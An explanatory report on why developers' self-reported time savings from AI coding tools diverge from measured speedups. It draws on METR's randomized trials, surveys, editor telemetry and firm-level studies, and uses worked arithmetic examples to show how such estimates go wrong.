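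The figure of 1.2 is also right only if developers spend the hours they save on work as useful as the rest of their work. Atlassian's respondents most often put the time into improving code quality, followed by new features, engineering culture and documentation. Some of this may be worth more than the work it replaced and some less, but a count of hours gives it all equal weight.

Checking AI-generated code can remove much of the time AI saves. If AI saves eight hours of writing but adds three hours of testing and repairs, the net saving is five hours, so 40 hours of work takes 35, a speedup of 1.14. If checking takes all eight hours, there is no speedup. A respondent could reasonably report eight hours in either case, because "time saved" may mean the saving before or after subtracting the time spent checking. According to DoNews's AI-generated summary of JetBrains' 2026 report, 58% of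 developers need to do extra review of AI-generated code.

Sometimes the extra work falls on another person. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. Suppose a developer and a team leader each work 40 hours a week. If AI saves the developer eight hours but the leader spends five more hours correcting the results, the pair needs 77 hours for work that used to take 80, a speedup of 1.04. The speedup calculated from the developer's answer alone would be 1.25.

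## What self-reports can and cannot show about real speedup

Every survey figure for hours saved relies on developers' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. They can time the work they do with AI, but they can't check their guesses by repeating a task without it, because by then they know the solution.

An experiment can measure speedup without relying on developers' guesses. Researchers collect a list of tasks, randomly choose which ones developers may use AI for, and compare the average completion times with and without AI allowed. Tasks vary in difficulty, but with many tasks, those differences tend to even out between the two groups.

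### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran such an experiment between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

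Before each coin flip, the developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. After the study they estimated how much AI had changed their times. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in task time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
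| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for that using the developers' own forecasts of difficulty, which gave the 19% estimate. METR (2026) reports a confidence interval of +2% to +39%.

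Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. At the measured average slowdown of 19%, it takes 119 minutes with AI. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% would estimate that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it (119 / 0.8). They would therefore report that AI saved 30 minutes, when it actually added 19.

The slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgment. Even if AI added only 2% to task time, the favorable end of the interval, the developers' estimate would still be 22 percentage points too optimistic. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the more robust conclusion and suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

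That suspicion is reasonable. The study had only sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and much of the knowledge needed to change them was not written down. AI seemed to slow the developers down more on familiar kinds of task, and several found it useful for unfamiliar ones. The tools also predate the rapid spread of coding agents, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed in late 2026.

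### Why the guess goes wrong

The developers in METR's trial knew how long they had worked but misjudged the difference that AI made. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on their reported times and 25% based on the length of the recordings. They were also fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer.

One possible reason is that easier work seems faster. A participant told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. Many developers surveyed in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also described their gains as reduced effort. One wrote that mechanical jobs such as updating tests were "10x less effort", which doesn't mean they were done ten times faster.

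Ease probably isn't the whole explanation. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of staff who use coding agents, found almost no correlation (0.11) between the hours people said they saved and their ratings of mental load. If respondents routinely mistook easy work for fast work, those with a lighter load should have reported clearly larger savings.

Developers may also forget time they spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. In METR's screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, or about 15 minutes of the 119-minute task. Forgetting all of that would make the task seem to take 104 minutes, which is still longer than the 100 minutes it would take without AI, so something else must have contributed to the perceived saving. Forgetting time spent on prompting and failed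 attempts would add to the error. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it. Survey respondents, who keep no record of each task, probably forget more than METR's participants did.

AI also changes which tasks people take on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made their output. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

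METR illustrates the difference with a website that would take 30 times as long to build without AI. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on it and works at the old pace for the other 36. The same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the speedup is 3.9x. But without AI, the researcher would have spent those 4 hours on something else instead of spending 120 hours on the website. If that other work was worth as much as the website, AI added no value that week.

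Pressure to look productive is harder to document. Anonymous respondents to a Stack Overflow survey have little reason to impress anyone, but people answering an employer's questionnaire may know that management paid for the tools and expects results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party question AI companies' staff. METR's survey offers some related evidence, since METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have lowered their estimates because they remembered the earlier trial, but it is unclear whether that made them more accurate or just more pessimistic. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

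Finally, developers can be right about their own speed while their employer gains much less. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed activity records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes in output at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. After firms adopted agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of finished work items rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and Chen and Stratton rule out an increase of more than 12%.

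The obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of submissions needed revision. The hours-saved question in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* would not capture this extra work, because it covers only the respondent's own tools, not time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

### How experiments can understate the gain

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. This time the results leaned toward a speedup. METR estimates that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval: 38% reduction to 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% reduction to 9% increase). These estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include zero change.

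METR doesn't trust these estimates either, and thinks they are probably too low. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

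An experiment can understate the speedup from AI if developers withhold tasks that AI helps with. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts four of them to 40 minutes and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 1,000 minutes to 760, a speedup of 1.32. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI helps with, the total for the remaining eight falls from 800 minutes to 680, and the measured speedup is only 1.18. If the developer withholds all four, there is no measured speedup.

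The original trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that they left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and large, open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more.

Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. If the tasks developers withheld from the experiment were mostly ones where they expected large savings, the overall speedup estimate would be too low.

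Agents also make task time harder to measure in both experiments and surveys. Some participants worked on another task while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long either task had taken.

METR has since tried to measure acceleration across a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined benchmark results, data on staffing and computing power, employee surveys and interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. It is strong evidence that AI was speeding up development at Anthropic, but the pace at which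 models improve can't be converted into the time a developer saves on a task.

### Other comparisons of perception and measurement

Developers don't always overestimate their speedup. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot in which freelancers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at about 35%. The exercise was short, self-contained and of a kind common in AI training data. The paper attributes the two trials' different results to task complexity. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their tools and their participants' experience.

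METR knows of no study besides its own 2025 trial that compares survey answers with field-experiment results for the same people on the same measure. Many other studies measure one or the other. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found mostly positive results, especially in studies of perceived productivity. Studies with objective measures reported substantially more neutral and negative results.

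Telemetry, the automatic record of what people do in their software, does not rely on their memory. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by JetBrains and the University of California, Irvine, analyzed logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors from October 2022 to October 2024. Half had used JetBrains AI Assistant every month from April 2024 onward, and half had never used it. The study also surveyed 62 developers who had used AI coding tools.

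| | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | What survey respondents said about AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% more productive |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edit code more often, 50% no change |
| Debugging sessions | no clear trend | −0.46 | 48% better code quality, 10% worse |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% use more outside code, 19% less |
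| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switch context more, 21% less |

AI users' deletions grew faster than non-users' even relative to typing, with 17 more deletions for every 100 additional characters typed, compared with 10 among non-users. AI users also switched between the editor and other windows more often over time, yet 53% of survey respondents reported no change in how often they switched context. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes working habits in ways developers often don't notice.

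That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The survey respondents were not the people in the logs, so the logs can't show that any particular respondent was wrong. The AI users were also more active in the editor than the non-users, and some "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or Copilot instead.

More importantly for speedup, the amount developers type doesn't measure how much work they finish. A developer who types and deletes more may be finishing more work or just reworking poor suggestions, and one who hands a task to an agent may finish it while typing very little. Counts of finished code can also mislead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He infers that coding agents alone more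 than doubled researchers' output, but only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

### What self-reports are good for

Self-reports are good evidence about use, attitudes and complaints. Developers know whether they used an agent this week, whether they like it and what annoys them about it, so the main doubts are about who answers the survey and how they understand the questions.

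Trends in time saved are hard to establish from self-reports, even when the question and the type of respondent stay the same. Suppose developers report saving 5 hours a week one year and 7 the next. If they overstate the saving by 3 hours both times, the true saving rose from 2 hours to 4, and the reported 2-hour increase is correct. But if the overstatement grew from 3 hours to 5, the true saving stayed at 2. The overstatement could grow because developers become more enthusiastic about AI or use it more for tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

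Two sets of self-reports can agree with each other and still disagree with a measurement. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, which is close to the speedup that developers in the first trial expected at about that time. But the trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove the survey respondents wrong.

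Self-reports are poor evidence on the size of a speedup. In METR's survey, the same people gave median answers from 1.4x to 3x depending on the question. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing, its coarse answer options and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

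Still, self-reports capture some benefits that a task-timing experiment misses. In its first trial, METR fixed the list of tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI, so the trial couldn't count work that developers would take on only because AI had made it easier. Timing tasks also doesn't measure what developers learn. One participant got Cursor to write a kind of test they had never written before, which might help them with later tasks even if it saved no time on that one.

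Effort matters too, and only the person doing the work can report it. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of technical agent users said agents had reduced their mental load and 31% said agents had increased it. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it even if it had not made them faster.

To make surveys more useful, METR recommends defining exactly what respondents should estimate, preferably the value of their work rather than its speed. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more impartially. Surveys are cheap and can reach far more people than a trial.

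### Why trust is a poor guide to speedup

Developers can distrust an AI tool and still work faster with it if checking its output is quick. Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed one developer who turned to AI immediately when stuck on naming or documentation but triple-checked anything it wrote. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* similarly found mostly positive results for speed and output across the literature, alongside frequent criticism of the tools.

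High trust can slow a developer down. Suppose AI saves 10 minutes of writing on each task, but one draft in five contains a hidden bug that takes 60 minutes to repair if it surfaces later. A trusting developer who skips the check spends an average of 12 minutes per task on repairs, for a net loss of 2 minutes. A distrustful developer spends 5 minutes checking every draft and catches each bug while it takes only 10 minutes to fix. Checking and fixing take an average of 7 minutes per task, for a net saving of 3 minutes.

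Trust can also fall while speedup rises. As agents improve, developers may give them harder tasks, on which they save more time but see more mistakes.
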